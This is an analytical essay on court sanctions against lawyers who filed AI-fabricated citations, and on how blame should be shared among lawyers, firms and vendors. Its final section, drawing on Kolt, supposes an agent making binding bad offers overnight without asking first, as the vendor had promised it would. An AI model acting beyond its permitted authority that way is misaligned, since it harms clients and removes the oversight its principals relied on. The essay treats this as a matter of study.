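Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, knew his motion cited fake cases before the judge questioned them. The Denver Gazette reports that on the morning of a hearing in May 2023, he texted his paralegal, "I think all of my case cites from ChatGPT are garbage." According to Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions*, he neither told the judge nor withdrew the motion. When the judge expressed doubts about the cases, Crabill blamed a legal intern. Six days later, he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT. In *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023), the Presiding Disciplinary Judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he would serve 90 days if he completed two years of probation. If Crabill had withdrawn the motion that morning, he would still have been at fault for not reading the cases, but he would not have lied to a judge.

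The Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* shows how carrying on after a warning can increase a fine. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) sets out the sequence. By 4 April 2025 the plaintiffs had cited nine nonexistent cases in two briefs, and the defendants had pointed out the first two. On 2 May the plaintiffs filed a reply with six more, along with fabricated quotations attributed to eight real sources. The judge fined their lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $500 for each case and $1,000 for each of the eight quotations, a total of $15,500, of which $11,000 was for the reply. If Brigandi had stopped and checked after the warning, the fine on the same scale would have been $4,500.

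The amended briefs made matters worse. They omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law, and one invented passage stayed in with only its quotation marks removed. The judge wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a coverup". He dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and awarded the defendants $94,704 in legal fees. Brigandi has since said he never used AI, and the judge thought one of the plaintiffs had probably used it to draft the briefs. The plaintiffs' appeal was pending in October 2026.

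In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Heather Hersh learned of the errors from the court. She first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges looked up the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. She did not admit to using AI until they asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the fine would probably have been lower if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

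William Rounds, one of the two lawyers in *LNU*, had a better opportunity than Hersh to correct the error. He found the nonexistent cases himself while preparing for oral argument, and the government's brief had not mentioned them. But his colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, told the court that they were typographical errors and offered as replacements two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the argument. At the hearing Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Their clients won the appeal, but the Ninth Circuit fined both men $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the sanctions were severe because of their "repeated failure of candor" and that an honest first correction might have led to lighter ones.

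A firm that admitted its error quickly did much better. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a law firm satisfied the court by promptly acknowledging two fake citations and voluntarily taking remedial steps.

These cases don't show exactly how much candour reduces a fine, because they also differ in how many fakes there were and whether anyone else had to pay for them. The best available figure comes from *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal decided in March 2026. The court's list of fines called for at least $16,500, but the court capped the fine at $10,000. It cited the lawyer's detailed explanation, the new office procedures, and the fact that the lawyer had responded before the court first published its list. Explaining the error and fixing the office therefore saved at most $6,500, or 39%.

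Late candour can also help. In the other half of the Upper Tribunal's ruling, an immigration adviser named Tahir Mohammed first stated "unequivocally" that he had not used AI to draft his grounds of appeal, which cited an invented case. He later accepted that he could not rule it out, and guessed that he had clicked on AI mode in a Google search. The day before the hearing, he reported himself to his regulators. The judges said they would otherwise have referred him themselves, but no longer needed to.

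### When a junior's error is the supervisor's fault

The judges referred Rasheed to the SRA in November 2025, in a ruling that the tribunal published the following February. His brother, Waheed Malik, had drafted 20 pages of legal argument for a Pakistani student challenging a visa refusal, and the judge in that case could not find four of the authorities cited. Rasheed, who was also the firm's compliance officer, had not checked them. He said his mother's illness had distracted him, but the medical evidence concerned a later month.

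They called the case "principally about supervision" and thought it made no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors. They held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help a junior lawyer develop.

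That reason does not apply to AI agents, which have no careers for a supervisor to neglect. A solicitor who works alone with 40 agents and misses a false citation is closer to the lawyer who did not check his or her own work. The ruling applies fully to a partner whose associates run the agents, because those associates need someone to show them what a bad draft looks like, and a partner who never opens the sources cannot do that.

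### Dividing blame among lawyers

American judges often have to divide responsibility among several lawyers on one filing, and their treatment of local counsel in particular has varied widely from case to case. In a Kansas patent case, The Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case* lists fines for four lawyers. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the one who had used ChatGPT also lost his admission to the court. In the Pennsylvania case, where two lawyers had let a new lawyer's draft through without reading it, Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports a much lighter order for one of the two.

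| Case | Lawyer with most responsibility | Other signers | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, February 2026 | $5,000 | $3,000 each for two | $1,000 |
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | $4,000 | None | Must share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers |
| *Couvrette*, 2025 to 2026 | $95,999 | None | $14,206 |

Local counsel owed anything from nothing to $14,206, and whether they had signed the filings does not explain the differences. The Pennsylvania local counsel signed the memorandum and owed no fine, while Timothy Murphy, in *Couvrette*, signed none of the briefs and owed 15% of the opponents' fees. The Oregon judge blamed Murphy for exercising no oversight after the court had specifically encouraged local counsel to help, but added that local counsel do not ordinarily have to verify the lead lawyer's citations. That limit is sensible if the lead lawyer verifies them, but in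 most of these cases nobody had asked whether the lead lawyer had.

### The firm and the software vendor

Firms usually pay less than the individuals, if they pay at all. In a New York trip-and-fall appeal, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $8,000 and the firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). That division is reasonable when a lawyer ignores a sound policy, but it is too lenient on the firm if the firm decided how many agents each person would run, what tools they would use and how many hours they had for review. Judges could ask who set the workload, just as the Sixth Circuit asked the lawyer in *Farris* who had written his brief.

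These orders do not fault the vendors. In the Pennsylvania case, the eight fake citations came from what was described as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026), but the lawyer still paid the $4,000. As far as the court is concerned, this is correct, because the vendor made no promise to the judge and the lawyers could have looked up the cases.

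Between the vendor and the firm, though, the vendor should answer for what it alone controls. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the firm's tests no longer apply to the product it is using. If the vendor advertises accuracy it has not measured, the firm may check too little of the output. A firm that wants to recover its losses will generally need a contract claim or a separate lawsuit. Before buying, it should therefore negotiate for notice of model changes, access to logs and a commitment that the vendor will pay some of the cost when the product fails.

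### Fuses and crumple zones

If courts punish lawyers while vendors and firms mostly escape, one could object that the supervisor is there only to take the blame. Akber Datoo makes this point by comparing a nominal supervisor to a fuse. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, makes a related argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

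One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, suddenly in manual control, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish argues that long reliance on automation had left them poorly prepared to take over, and that they had not designed the system that handed them control.

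Unlike those pilots, a lawyer with 40 agents chose the workload. The lawyer started the agents, chose their tasks, and could have stopped at five. No one can review 400 items properly in six hours, but the lawyer could have worked that out beforehand with the review-time formula. The lawyer is to blame for starting more work than anyone could check, and the error that escaped is evidence of that decision.

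This reply assumes that the supervisor had a real choice. Suppose a firm assigns the 40 agents to a first-year associate, who, on the earlier figures, can deal with about 51 of the 400 items a day. She did not choose the workload and might lose her job if she refused it, so Elish's description fits her well. The firm bears more of the blame than she does. The Upper Tribunal's reasoning adds to the firm's share, because the firm is also failing to train her.

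She can still tell the partner in writing that she can review only 51 items, and she can decline to sign what she has not checked. In six hours she can check one brief with 30 citations, so if two are due, she should sign one and send the other back. An associate who does this and then misses an error in a low-risk item has done all that anyone could ask of her. If she clicks "approve" on everything and signs both briefs, a court can sanction her for the one she did not check, since a supervisor's instruction does not excuse a clear breach. To correct for the crumple zone, the court should sanction the firm as well rather than excuse her, because excusing her would make her signature meaningless.

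### A good sample that missed one error

A different supervisor might do everything right and still let an error through. Suppose a firm has 400 appointment reminders. The supervisor draws a random sample of 60, decides beforehand what would trigger a wider check, checks the sample against the clients' files and finds nothing wrong. But one of the other 340 reminders has the wrong time, and a client misses a meeting.

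The law of negligence offers a way to decide whether the supervisor should have read all 400. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether somebody should have been on board. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

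B < P × L

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. In the running example, 5% of items are flawed and the reviewer notices 90% of the flaws, so reading one more item prevents an average of 0.045 escaped errors. At $300 an hour, six minutes of reading costs $30. Reading every item is worthwhile only if an escaped error causes more than about $667 of harm ($30 / 0.045). A missed meeting that the client can rebook probably costs much less, so sampling was reasonable and the supervisor does not deserve discipline. The firm should still apologise and compensate the client for any loss.

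The answer changes if the wrong entry was a court deadline. Missing the deadline might destroy a claim worth $20,000, so spending $30 to read the entry would have prevented an expected loss of $900. A supervisor who checked deadlines only by sampling was negligent, even if the sample was drawn well.

The same comparison supports checking every citation in a brief. The full check described earlier cost $1,800 and cut the chance of a false citation in a 30-citation brief from about 45% to 6%. It pays for itself if a brief with a false citation causes more than about $4,600 of harm ($1,800 / 0.39). In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the opponents' fees came to $26,315 for three appeals, or nearly $8,800 each, according to Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*. Those fees covered more than the work caused by the fake citations, but they don't include the court's time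 or the harm to the client.

Hand's formula has weaknesses as a guide to blame. The probabilities are guesses, and someone who looks back after an error will tend to guess high. The formula also does not replace the signing duty, since a judge will not excuse a citation to a fake case just because checking was expensive. A client who sues for malpractice usually has to prove an actual loss, which would be difficult for the clients in *LNU*, who won.

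A more serious gap is that negligence law mostly examines how carefully someone acts and seldom how often, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out in 1980. If a firm adds agents to double its output of reminders and samples them just as well, twice as many errors get out, even though each reminder received reasonable care. Strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault, would make the firm consider those extra errors before adding agents. For sampled work, it would be fair for firms to promise clients compensation without proof of fault, and for regulators to reserve discipline for bad design or carelessness. Firms would pass some of the cost on to clients, but at present the cost falls on whichever client receives the bad item.

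### Kolt's doubts about monitoring

All of this assumes that a supervisor who tries to monitor agents can do so. Noam Kolt, a law professor who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, questions that assumption in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). When people delegate work, the worker may know more than they do or want something different. Economists and lawyers traditionally address this problem with incentives, monitoring and penalties for breaches. Kolt argues that these methods may fail for AI agents, because people often cannot interpret the agents' decisions and cannot follow the speed and scale of their work.

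Monitoring a clerk works partly because the clerk knows that someone may check, and partly because a supervisor who asks about one odd decision usually learns something about how the clerk will make the next. Supervisors can't safely assume that either is true of an AI agent. Using a second AI system to keep up with the first brings back the problem that both may make the same errors.

Kolt's doubts matter most for agents that act while nobody is watching. If an agent negotiates with 50 opponents overnight, the supervisor may find out in the morning that it has made a bad offer to each of them, and a log can't undo an offer that an opponent has accepted. The doubts matter less for a drafted brief, because the lawyer can check it before filing.

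In the overnight negotiation, Kolt's argument counts against the supervisor. A lawyer who knew that nobody could follow the agent's decisions, and let it make binding offers anyway, is not excused by having monitored it as well as anyone could. It is unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible, but the lawyer could have withheld the power to make offers. If the vendor had said that the agent would ask before making any offer, and the agent did not, the vendor should bear much of the loss.
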